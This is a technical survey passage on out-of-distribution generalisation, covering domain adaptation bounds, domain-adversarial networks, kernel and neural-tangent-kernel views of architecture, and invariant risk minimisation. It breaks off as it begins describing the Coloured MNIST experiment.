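# Out-of-distribution generalisation: domain adaptation, invariant learning and the missing theory of architecture

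## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model trained on data from one distribution, the source, to predict well on data from another, the target. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation system that learns from United Nations documents and then translates whatever its users type. Two groups of theorists have done relevant work, largely separately. Those who study domain adaptation and invariant learning ask how source and target must be related for a model trained on the source to predict well on the target, and they mostly treat the model as a black box. Others study how a network's architecture, such as its depth or its use of one filter at every position of an image, affects what it learns, but they mostly assume that source and target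 are the same.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) illustrates the problem with a network that learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. The top-left pixel is red in every training photo, and the network is then given a photo in which it is yellow. Nobody seriously expects this change to cause trouble, but two rules fit the training photos perfectly. One is "cat". The other is "cat XOR pixel", which gives the same answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. A network can represent either rule about equally easily, and more red-pixel photos would not help it choose between them. Something other than the data has to favour one rule, and Aaronson and colleagues propose sparsity, a preference for rules that depend on few input features.

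### Risk, and where the usual guarantee stops

A loss function scores a single prediction, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor f under a distribution P is its expected loss,

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

With the 0–1 loss, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows P. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) replaces it with the average loss on the training examples and chooses the predictor with the lowest average.

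Why should a low average on the sample mean a low risk? Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the standard proof for a finite set H of candidate predictors. Fix one predictor h before looking at the data. Its losses on N independent examples are N draws with mean R_P(h), so by Hoeffding's inequality their average misses R_P(h) by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2Nε²). ERM picks its predictor after looking, so the statement has to hold for all candidates at once, and adding up their failure probabilities gives 2|H|exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving, with probability 1 − δ every candidate's average is within

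ε = √[(log 2|H| + log 1/δ) / 2N]

of its risk. With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is about three percentage points. For infinite sets a measure of capacity called the VC dimension takes over the role of log |H|.

The proof needs matching distributions in its first step, where the losses have mean R_P(h) because P produced the examples. If the target is a different distribution Q, the theorem is still true but has no bearing on R_Q(h). In the pixel example, the theorem applies correctly to both rules, and each has zero source error, but on a target of yellow-pixel photos one has zero error and the other is always wrong.

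The problem can be partly fixed by assuming that some rule in H produces the labels, and that any set of inputs with probability at least ε under the target has at least r times that probability under the source. A predictor with target error ε then has source error at least rε, so its errors would show up in training, and Aaronson and colleagues prove that roughly 1/r times as many examples suffice. They add that most cases of practical interest fall outside this result, because the target may contain inputs that the source never produces, and then r can be zero. A distribution's support is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability or density. The training data do not constrain the labels outside the source's support. Zhao gives an example of two target problems that agree wherever the source has data and have opposite labels elsewhere. A learner with only source data cannot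 tell them apart, so it must fail on at least one. Every positive result in this field therefore requires an assumption about how source and target are related.

### What can change between source and target

A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, as p(x)p(y|x) and as p(y)p(x|y). The common assumptions each hold one factor still.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a hospital starts to see older patients, but a patient of a given age with a given X-ray is as likely to be ill as before. If the source and target supports overlap, a learner can correct for the change by weighting each training example by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of target to source density. The pixel example is also covariate shift, since a cat is still a cat when a pixel turns yellow, but reweighting cannot help because no training photo has a yellow pixel. Covariate shift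 therefore includes both problems that reweighting solves and problems that no amount of source data can solve.

Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector whose training set contains 0.1% pneumonia cases and which, one January, flags 5% of patients. Suppose that 90% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do, in every season. A coughing patient then has pneumonia with probability 0.9% when prevalence is 0.1%, and 32% when prevalence is 5%. Because p(y|x) has risen more than thirtyfold, anyone who assumed covariate shift would badly underestimate the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia. Which assumption is plausible often depends on whether x causes y or y causes x. Diseases cause symptoms, so a change in how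 common a disease is does not change its symptoms.

The covariate shift and label shift assumptions can hold together. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the case where the input determines the label with certainty. If the target data then differ from the source data only in having more cats and fewer dogs, the distribution of labels given inputs and the distribution of inputs given labels both stay the same. In such cases the book recommends methods built for label shift, because labels are usually far simpler than inputs.

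In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy cloudiness in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this the most severe form of shift and lists new diagnostic criteria and clinical guidelines among its causes. Old labels can then be misleading, and unlabelled images from the new period may not reveal the change.

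### What the learner has to work with

In domain adaptation the learner has labelled source data and some target data, which is usually unlabelled but sometimes includes a few labels. Even unlabelled data can be very useful under the right assumption. In the cough example, suppose that 14% of January's patients cough. Under label shift the prevalence q has to satisfy 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.14, so the hospital can work out that q is 5% without any January diagnoses. Lipton and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of classes and to any classifier whose confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each answer for each true class) is invertible. The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, but the method requires that p(x|y) is stable and that the source data include examples of every class that occurs in the target.

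In domain generalisation there are no target data. The learner has labelled data from several environments instead, such as several hospitals or cameras, and has to infer from their differences what will hold in a new one. Arjovsky measures success by the worst case, the maximum of the risk R^e(f) over all environments e that might occur. The measure has a known drawback, which Arjovsky admits: one very noisy environment can dominate it. Arjovsky's simplest example generates data in three lines, where each "noise" is an independent standard Gaussian:

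X₁ = noise
Y = X₁ + noise
X₂ = βY + noise

Only β differs between environments. Suppose the training data come from environments with β = 10 and β = 20. Least squares on the pooled data gives a predictor of about 0.18X₁ + 0.05X₂, with an average squared error of 0.18, while using X₁ alone gives an error of 1. In an environment with β = −200, the pooled predictor's error rises to about 277, while that of X₁ is still 1. X₂ is a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the label changes between environments. That relation already differs between β = 10 and β = 20, but pooling the data discards this information. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is an attempt to use it in a training objective.

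### Replacing a network by a kernel

None of these definitions mentions what kind of model f is. Theorists who do care about the model usually replace the network by something they can calculate with, a kernel. A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs (formally, an inner product of feature vectors). A kernel predictor is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

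f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + α_N k(x, x_N),

and the kernel's function space consists of all such sums, for any choice of inputs, and their limits. Each function in the space has a size, the norm ‖f‖. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function that minimises

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

The solution has weights α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the table of similarities among the training inputs. As the penalty λ goes to zero, the solution approaches the smallest function that fits every training example exactly, if one exists.

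The cats and dogs show how this works. Reduce each photo to two numbers: s is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and p is +1 for a red pixel and −1 for a yellow one. The rule "cat" is then the function s, and "cat XOR pixel" is the product sp. Take the kernel

k(x, x′) = 1 + a·ss′ + 0.5·pp′ + c·(sp)(s′p′),

with a = 0.5 and c = 0.1 in kernel A, and the two values swapped in kernel B. An eigenfunction of a kernel is a function φ for which averaging k(x, x′)φ(x′) over x′ returns φ(x) times a constant, the eigenvalue. If all four kinds of photo are equally common, the eigenfunctions here are 1, s, p and sp, and their eigenvalues are 1, a, 0.5 and c. A function with a large eigenvalue has a small norm, so ridge regression makes more use of it.

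| Pair of photos | Kernel A | Kernel B |
|---|---|---|
| Same animal, same pixel colour | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Different animal, same pixel colour | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same animal, different pixel colour | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Different animal, different pixel colour | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Training on one red-pixel cat, labelled +1, and one red-pixel dog, labelled −1, with λ close to zero gives weights of +0.83 and −0.83 for both kernels. For a yellow-pixel cat, kernel A gives 0.83 × (0.9 − 0.1) = +0.67, which classifies it as a cat, while kernel B gives −0.67, which classifies it as a dog. A positive λ shrinks these numbers without changing their signs. The two kernels agree on every pair of red-pixel photos, so no experiment using only such photos could distinguish them. The eigenvalues under the training distribution don't distinguish them either, because when every pixel is red, s and sp are the same function,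 and its eigenvalue is a + c = 0.6 for both kernels.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) describes kernel regression as a competition between eigenfunctions for a limited total of "learnability". An eigenfunction's learnability is its overlap with what the kernel predicts when that eigenfunction is the true rule, and the total cannot exceed the number of training examples. In kernel A, over all four kinds of photo, the constant has a learnability of 0.67, s 0.83, p 0.33 and sp 0.17, which add up to two, the number of training photos. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) concludes that, when the training and test distributions match, a task needs few examples if most of the true function lies in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

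The link to networks is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A gradient step taken to correct the output at one input x′ changes the weights, and so moves the output at every other input x as well. How far it moves depends on

Θ(x, x′) = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂θⱼ · ∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ,

where the sum runs over all weights θⱼ. For the linear model f = θ₁s + θ₂p the derivatives are s and p, so Θ is ss′ + pp′ whatever the weights. In a network with hidden layers the derivatives depend on the weights, and Θ generally moves during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that, with suitable scaling, this movement vanishes as the layers become infinitely wide. The kernel settles on a formula that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and it stays there. For squared loss, the part of the error that lies along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue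 μ then shrinks like exp(−μt) with training time t. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) adds that a sufficiently wide, fully trained network of ReLU units, which output max(0, z), makes the same predictions as kernel regression with the NTK.

Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks, but other architectures have their own kernels. Researchers had to derive these by hand until software such as *Neural Tangents* (2019) automated the work. They can therefore study the effect of convolution or depth through the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues of the corresponding kernel.

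Fixed-kernel models leave out feature learning, the change in a network's internal features during training. So does the random feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random initial values while only the output weights train. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) treats this model both as an approximation to a kernel and as a stylised network. The omission matters even for functions that depend on a single direction in the input. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) shows that training with fixed features fails on such functions, although networks can learn them when their features change.

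### Two meanings of "invariance"

Both groups of theorists use the word "invariance", but they mean different things by it. In work on architecture, a function f is invariant to a set of transformations if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the set. For example, a network that applies one filter at every position and then averages over positions gives the same output wherever a cat appears in the picture, apart from edge effects. This can be verified from the network's structure, without data. The theory often assumes that the data have the same symmetry. In *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026), for example, sampling from a symmetric distribution means first drawing an orbit, which is an image together with all its transformed copies, and then drawing one member of it, typically uniformly. Under this assumption, the source distribution already includes pictures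 in which the cat has been shifted.

In work on environments, invariance is a relation between a representation (the function that turns an input into features) and a collection of distributions. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) requires the label's distribution given the features to be the same in every environment. In Arjovsky's example, X₁ meets this requirement and X₂ does not, and inspecting the model's architecture could not establish either fact.

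Neither property implies the other. Arjovsky also discusses a classifier that learns from photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. Such a classifier could be invariant to translation and still rely on the colour of the ground, because shifting the image doesn't change that colour. Conversely, a classifier that detects a cow's outline only in the middle of the frame may work equally well in every country but fail when the cow stands to one side.

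Building a network to ignore too many transformations can also make it fail. *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (2021) reports 12 image and sequence tasks in which the label depended on some transformations but not others. In one task, the training images were all upright and unflipped, but the order of their colour channels varied. Standard networks failed in new environments when the label did not depend on a transformation that had never varied in training, such as rotation. Networks forced to be invariant to every candidate transformation failed when the label depended on one of them, such as a change in the order of the colour channels.

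## Domain adaptation: the Ben-David bound and domain-adversarial networks

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the best-known guarantee for domain adaptation with unlabelled target data. It is meant for cases like a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. People mostly agree on what counts as spam, but each receives a different mix of messages.

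### The bound and its proof

Let H be the set of classifiers the learner can choose from, each of which answers 0 or 1. Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a classifier h on source and target. Write ε_S(h, h′) and ε_T(h, h′) for the probability that h and h′ disagree on a random source or target input. Then every h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ*.

The HΔH-divergence d_HΔH measures how differently the two input distributions treat disagreements within H:

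d_HΔH = 2 · max |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in H.

It runs from 0 to 2. The joint error λ* is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that any single classifier in H achieves, and h* is the classifier that achieves it.

The proof combines three inequalities. If h is wrong on a target input, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*). By the definition of the divergence, ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH. If h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Together they give the bound, with λ* = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

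In the cats-and-dogs example, the divergence depends on which rules H contains. If H contains both "cat" and "cat XOR pixel", the two rules never disagree on a red-pixel source and always disagree on a yellow-pixel target, so half the divergence is 1 and the bound allows any target error. If H contains only "cat" and its opposite, "dog", the two rules disagree on every photo in both domains. The divergence and λ* are then both 0, and the bound correctly gives "cat" a target error of 0. The pixel changes just as much in both cases, but in the second class no disagreement depends on it.

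Total variation, a more familiar distance, compares the probabilities of all possible sets of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a bound with total variation, but they replace this distance because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it includes differences that have no effect on any classifier in H.

### Which terms a learner can estimate

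The source error is easy to estimate from labelled source data. Unlabelled data are enough, in principle, to estimate the divergence. One method labels every source input 0 and every target input 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier's error rate, averaged over the two domains, is e, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right.

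Estimating the divergence this way has two problems. A classifier from H can only pick out regions where some h outputs 1, but the bound concerns regions where two classifiers disagree, which are usually more complicated. The trained classifier also may not be the best one, so its error gives a lower estimate of the divergence, while the bound needs an upper estimate. Ben-David and colleagues note that computing an upper estimate is intractable even for linear classifiers.

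Sampling error is also large. For a class of VC dimension d and m′ unlabelled examples from each domain, the bound with an estimated divergence has the extra term

4 √[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′],

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Ben-David and colleagues tried their theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at most 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With those numbers and 95% confidence the term comes to about 9, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews per product type.

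Estimating the joint error λ* requires target labels, because it includes the target error of h*. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They treat it as negligible for the reviews, reasoning that one classifier that gives positive words positive weight and negative words negative weight should work for every product.

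So they used the theory as a guide rather than as a source of numbers, and it did better in that role. When the target was clothing reviews, sources that were easier to tell apart from it led to higher target error. They also considered a learner that has a few target labels and minimises a weighted average of source and target error. In an example with a total divergence of 0.715, their formula gives the source data zero weight once there are about 3,130 labelled target reviews, however many source reviews are available. Beyond that point, the bias in the source data adds more error than the extra examples remove.

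### Training a network to hide the domain

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) turned this kind of bound into a training method. The divergence between source and target depends on the representation, so a network might learn features that make the two domains look alike while still classifying the source well.

Their network has a feature extractor with two heads on top. The task head predicts the label from the features, and the domain head predicts from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target. Let L_y be the task head's loss, which only source examples can supply, and L_d the domain head's loss, which needs no labels. The objective is

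E = average L_y on source − τ · (average L_d on source + average L_d on target),

where τ sets the weight of the domain part. The feature extractor and the task head minimise E. The domain head maximises it, which amounts to minimising its own loss. With weights θ_f, θ_y and θ_d for the feature extractor, task head and domain head, and learning rate η, the updates are

θ_f ← θ_f − η(∂L_y/∂θ_f − τ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)
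θ_y ← θ_y − η ∂L_y/∂θ_y
θ_d ← θ_d − ητ ∂L_d/∂θ_d.

Apart from the minus sign inside the first bracket, this is ordinary gradient descent on a network with two outputs. The minus sign moves the features in the direction that increases the domain head's loss. Ganin and colleagues implement it by inserting a "gradient reversal layer" between the features and the domain head. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass, so the method works with almost any feed-forward architecture.

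A toy experiment shows the intended effect. The source data formed two interlocking half-moons of 150 points each, one per class. The target data were a fresh, unlabelled sample of the same shapes, rotated by 35°. A standard network with 15 hidden units separated the source classes but misclassified part of the target. The domain-adversarial version classified both the source and the target points perfectly, and the target points were spread among the source points in its hidden layer.

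The objective is less closely tied to the theory than it appears. Ganin and colleagues say that the domain head should be able to represent everything the task head can. The HΔH-divergence requires a richer domain head, one that can represent the disagreements between any two task heads. Two linear classifiers typically disagree on a pair of opposite wedges, which no linear domain head can pick out.

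A more serious gap is that λ* can rise during training. When a network learns its features, the relevant λ* is the joint error of the best classifier acting on those features, and nothing in the objective E prevents that error from increasing.

### Perfect alignment with the wrong labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in one dimension. Source inputs are uniform on [−1, 0] and target inputs are uniform on [1, 2]. The label is 1 exactly when x lies between −1/2 and 3/2, so a single interval classifies both domains perfectly and λ* = 0. Now take the representation

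g(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0, and g(x) = x − 1 for x > 0.

It maps both domains to the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and no domain head could do better than guess. But the source input −0.25 and the target input 1.75 both land on 0.75, and the first has label 1 while the second has label 0. The same conflict occurs at every point of [0, 1] (apart from the boundaries). Whatever a classifier answers there, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

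ε_S + ε_T = 1

for every classifier on this representation. One that is perfect on the source is wrong on the whole target. The bound still holds, because λ* has gone from 0 to 1. In the original inputs this was covariate shift, and the representation has turned it into concept shift.

A different representation, g(x) = 1.5 − |x − 0.5|, would have worked. It also maps both domains uniformly onto [0, 1], but it reflects the target instead of shifting it. Label 1 then corresponds to the upper half of [0, 1] in both domains, so one threshold classifies everything correctly. The domain-adversarial objective has the same value for the good representation and the bad one, since both allow zero source error and perfect confusion of the domain head. Which one a network learns depends on its architecture, initial weights and course of training, and the bound doesn't account for any of these.

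Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces λ* with the difference between the source and target labelling rules, averaged over whichever domain gives the smaller value. This makes the danger more explicit, but estimating the new term, like estimating λ*, requires target labels.

Alignment has a further cost when the classes occur with different frequencies. Suppose that half the source photos show cats and 90% of the target photos do. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier on them answers "cat" equally often in both. One that is perfect on the source answers "cat" half the time, and must therefore be wrong on at least 40% of the target. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this,

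ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)²,

where D_Y and D_Z are the Jensen–Shannon distances (a measure of difference between distributions, from 0 to 1) between the two label distributions and between the two feature distributions. It applies whenever D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. The inequality is far from tight. For the cat photos under perfect alignment it gives about 0.07, although the counting argument gives 0.4. In the interval example it gives 0, because both domains have equally many zeros and ones, although the true sum is 1. Matching class frequencies is therefore not enough to make alignment safe.

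They then trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class frequencies differ. In all four transfer tasks that they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theorem but does not show that class frequencies were the only cause. The collections also differ in how the digits look, and training could have aligned features with the wrong labels, as in the interval example.

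### What no algorithm can do

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied which assumptions would let any algorithm avoid these failures, including one that makes better use of the unlabelled target data. A small divergence and a small λ* are together sufficient, even for plain ERM on the source. The paper proves that covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

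An example shows why a small λ* is needed. Points lie at regular, very small intervals along a line. The source uses the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target uses the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. H consists of threshold rules, which output 1 below some value and 0 above it. This is covariate shift, since a single (very jagged) rule labels every point. The divergence is tiny, because any interval contains almost the same share of odd and even points, yet every threshold has a joint error close to 1. If the even points are all labelled 0 instead, the learner's data do not change, so this is another pair of target problems that it cannot tell apart. Any classifier's target errors in the two versions sum to 1, so at least one of them is at least a half.

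An example with reweighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, shows why a small divergence is needed. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and their labels are 1 except between 0.97 and 0.99, where they are 0. Target inputs are uniform on [0.99, 1]. The best threshold for the source is 0.97, which has a source error of 1% and predicts 0 on the entire target. Reweighting the source towards the target produces the rule that always predicts 1. This cuts the target error from 100% to 0 if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are 0. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and λ* is at most 0.02.

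If the target labels are 0, this example violates covariate shift, because source inputs above 0.99 have label 1. The proof avoids this by interleaving source and target points in that range, as in the odd and even example, so that the two domains share no inputs there. By the theorem, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling consistent with the assumptions gives a target error of at least a half, with probability at least a half. Positive results under covariate shift, including those for kernel regression, need an additional assumption about how the two input distributions overlap.

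These are worst-case results, because the labelling is chosen after the algorithm, and jagged rules like the odd and even one may be rare in practice. But adaptation can be hard even under quite favourable assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) assume that source and target are strongly related and that some rule in a small class labels the target perfectly. The total number of examples needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also identify settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, and the number of labelled source examples needed is only what ordinary learning theory requires.

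### A test on 12,000 networks

A worst-case bound might still predict which real networks do well on a new domain. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested this in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (NeurIPS 2021). They trained about 12,000 image classifiers on three datasets: RotatedMNIST (handwritten digits at various angles), VLCS (photos from several collections) and PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches). They used plain ERM, which had recently matched most specialised methods on the DomainBed benchmark. For each choice of training environments, they drew 100 random settings of batch size, learning rate and similar options. They kept the target data out of training, and used half of it to compute the terms of the bound from each network's features and the other half to measure the network's actual error.

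The terms of the bound were of limited use in predicting which networks would generalise. The theory's assumptions mostly held, in that a single classifier could do well on both domains. But many networks performed well on the target even when the divergence was high, meaning that a classifier could easily tell source features from target features. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since an upper bound can be loose, but it shows that indistinguishable features are not necessary for success, and the interval example had already shown that they are not sufficient.

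Source accuracy was a useful predictor of target accuracy, but networks with the same source accuracy often differed widely on the target. Some quantities with no theory behind them, including the entropy of the network's predictions and the Fisher information, predicted target accuracy better than the terms of the bound. The entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The Fisher information measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the weights.

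Vedantam and colleagues did not compare architectures systematically, which limits the test's use for any theory of architecture. They used small convolutional networks for the digits and much larger residual networks for the other two datasets. They preferred to vary the training options and called architecture "arguably a second order effect" for this problem.

### Where the architecture enters

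The bound depends on a network's architecture only through H, the set of functions the network can represent. The size of H, measured by its VC dimension, determines the sampling error, and the functions in H determine the divergence and λ*. The bound does not account for how training chooses a function from H.

In the cats-and-dogs example, the function spaces of both kernels contain every function of animal and pixel colour, so both kernels give the same H, which contains all 16 ways of labelling the four kinds of photo. The source again has only red pixels and the target only yellow ones.

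| | Source error | ½ d_HΔH | λ* | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kernel B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A sharper proof would not help, because any bound that holds for all of H and depends on the chosen classifier only through its source error has to cover the worst classifier with that source error. In this example, that is the classifier learned with kernel B. The same limitation applies to two networks that can represent the same functions but tend to learn different ones.

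One possible fix is to make H smaller. With labels of +1 and −1, the function for "cat" has a squared norm of 2 under kernel A and 10 under kernel B, while the function for "cat XOR pixel" has a squared norm of 10 under A and 2 under B. If H contains only functions with a squared norm of at most 5, then under kernel A it includes the "cat" function but only scaled-down copies of the XOR function, and under kernel B the reverse. Classes of this kind need a loss that depends on the size of the output, and *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended the theory to arbitrary losses. But using the smaller class first requires showing that training stays inside it, which takes a separate analysis of the architecture and the training algorithm.

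Vedantam and colleagues instead applied the bound to the features of a trained network, which can give different values for two architectures. But those values are only available after training, and λ* still requires target labels, so this approach cannot be used to choose an architecture in advance. Zhao's 2026 monograph argues more broadly that deep learning theory has to study representation, training dynamics and the selection of a function together, not only a function class.

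### Gains from pre-training

Many current systems adapt a model pre-trained on a large and varied dataset, using a small amount of labelled target data. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) argue in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* that existing domain adaptation theory is insufficient for analysing this practice. Some of it relies on the density ratio between target and source, which is unknown in practice, and some relies on similarity measures that can become infinite when the supports of the two distributions differ greatly.

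Theories written specifically for pre-trained models have a different shortcoming. With m pre-training examples and n target examples, they typically bound the error by an expression of the form

m^(−α) + n^(−β),

where α and β are fixed positive numbers. Suppose β is 0.5 and n is 10,000. The second term is then 0.01, and no amount of pre-training can reduce it. More pre-training removes the first term but never makes a target example more valuable. Measurements of scaling laws show the opposite, with larger pre-trained models needing fewer target examples.

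The Ben-David bound doesn't explain this either, for a simpler reason. Pre-training might well produce features with a smaller divergence and a smaller λ*, but the theorem takes the features as given and has no quantity relating them to the amount of pre-training.

Fukuchi and colleagues propose an alternative called caulking. They split the pre-trained model into a feature extractor and a head, keep both fixed, and train only a small adapter between them on the target data. For example, a model that has learned to recognise beds in photographs might now have to recognise them in clip art. If the two problems differ only by a rotation and a shift in feature space, the adapter has to learn only those, and a few examples may be enough. They prove that if the necessary adapter becomes simpler as m grows, the error falls faster with n, so each target example does become more valuable. In their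 experiments with convolutional networks and with adding vision to language models, larger pre-trained models did work with shallower adapters. However, they assume this simplification in the theorem and do not derive it from the architecture or the pre-training data.

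## Invariant risk minimisation on Coloured MNIST

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) decides which features to keep by comparing labelled data from several environments, and it does not need the unlabelled data from the target domain that domain-adversarial training requires. The idea comes from a method for finding causes.

### From causes to invariant predictors

Suppose a set of variables contains all the direct causes of a label Y. The distribution of Y given those variables then stays the same when something else in the system changes, as long as nothing interferes with Y itself. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this fact into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction. In its linear form, they assume that for some set S* of inputs

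Y = μ + γ·X_S* + ε

in every environment, with the same coefficients γ and with noise ε that is independent of X_S* and has the same distribution everywhere. The procedure tries every subset of the inputs, discards those for which the data reject such a relation, and outputs the variables that all the surviving subsets share. S* itself survives with high probability, so the output is unlikely to contain anything outside S*. The user does not need to know what differs between the environments.

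This caution means the method can miss a real cause. In the earlier example, Y is X₁ plus noise and X₂ is βY plus noise, and the two environments differ only in β, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The subset {X₁} passes, and both subsets containing X₂ fail. But the empty subset also passes, because Y has the same distribution in both environments. The two subsets that pass have no variable in common, so the output is empty. Adding an environment in which X₁ varied more widely would rule out the empty subset and leave X₁ as the output.

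In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues set out to apply the same principle to data such as images. Causal relations hold between the objects in front of the camera, and hardly any hold between pixels, so searching for a subset of pixels would be the wrong approach. It would also be infeasible, because an image of 14 × 14 pixels with a red and a green channel has 392 inputs and therefore about 10¹¹⁸ subsets. Arjovsky and colleagues searched over representations instead.

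### The IRM problem

Let Φ be a representation and w a classifier that acts on its features. IRM is the problem

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on the features Φ has a lower risk than w.

The constraint makes w∘Φ an invariant predictor. For the squared loss and for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the constraint holds exactly when the mean label given the features is the same in every environment, for all feature values that the environments share.

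In the example, the feature X₁ satisfies the constraint because its best coefficient is 1 in both environments, while X₂ violates it because its best coefficient changes from 0.10 when β = 10 to 0.05 when β = 20. A representation that ignores both inputs also satisfies the constraint, but its squared error is 2, compared with 1 for X₁, so the objective selects X₁. IRM finds a useful predictor from the same two environments for which invariant causal prediction returned an empty output.

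### From IRM to IRMv1

The constraint puts a separate optimisation problem for each environment inside the main one, which makes IRM very hard to solve for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues simplify it step by step. They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty,

Σₑ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + τ·D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and τ sets the weight of the penalty.

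They then restrict w to linear classifiers with the squared loss, for which least squares gives the optimal classifier in closed form. The obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and that optimum, but it behaves badly. Take the features X₁ and cX₂, with w = (1, 0). When c is exactly 0, w is optimal and the distance is 0. When c is tiny but not 0, least squares undoes the shrinking by giving the second feature a weight proportional to 1/c, and the distance becomes enormous. So they measure how badly w violates the normal equations, which every least-squares solution satisfies:

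D(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

This is also 0 exactly when w is optimal among linear classifiers, and it changes smoothly with c.

D can still be reduced without changing any prediction, for example by dividing Φ by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000, which divides D by a million. Fixing w prevents this without restricting the predictions the model can make, because Φ can absorb any change in w. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that Φ can even output a single number, with w fixed at 1, so that Φ is the whole predictor.

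Finally, for the squared loss D is proportional to the squared derivative of the risk with respect to w at w = 1. Other losses have such a derivative too, which gives the practical version, IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + τ·(∂Rᵉ(wΦ)/∂w at w = 1)²] over Φ.

With a convex loss, the penalty is 0 when multiplying all the outputs by a common factor would not lower the risk in any environment. This is much weaker than the original constraint, which requires that no function of the features could lower the risk. Arjovsky and colleagues knew that non-invariant predictors might satisfy the weaker condition. The predictor that always outputs 0 can be one of these, but its high risk rules it out. They left open whether high risk would rule out all the others.

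### The experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the greyscale digit images of MNIST into a two-class problem with a misleading cue, in three steps:

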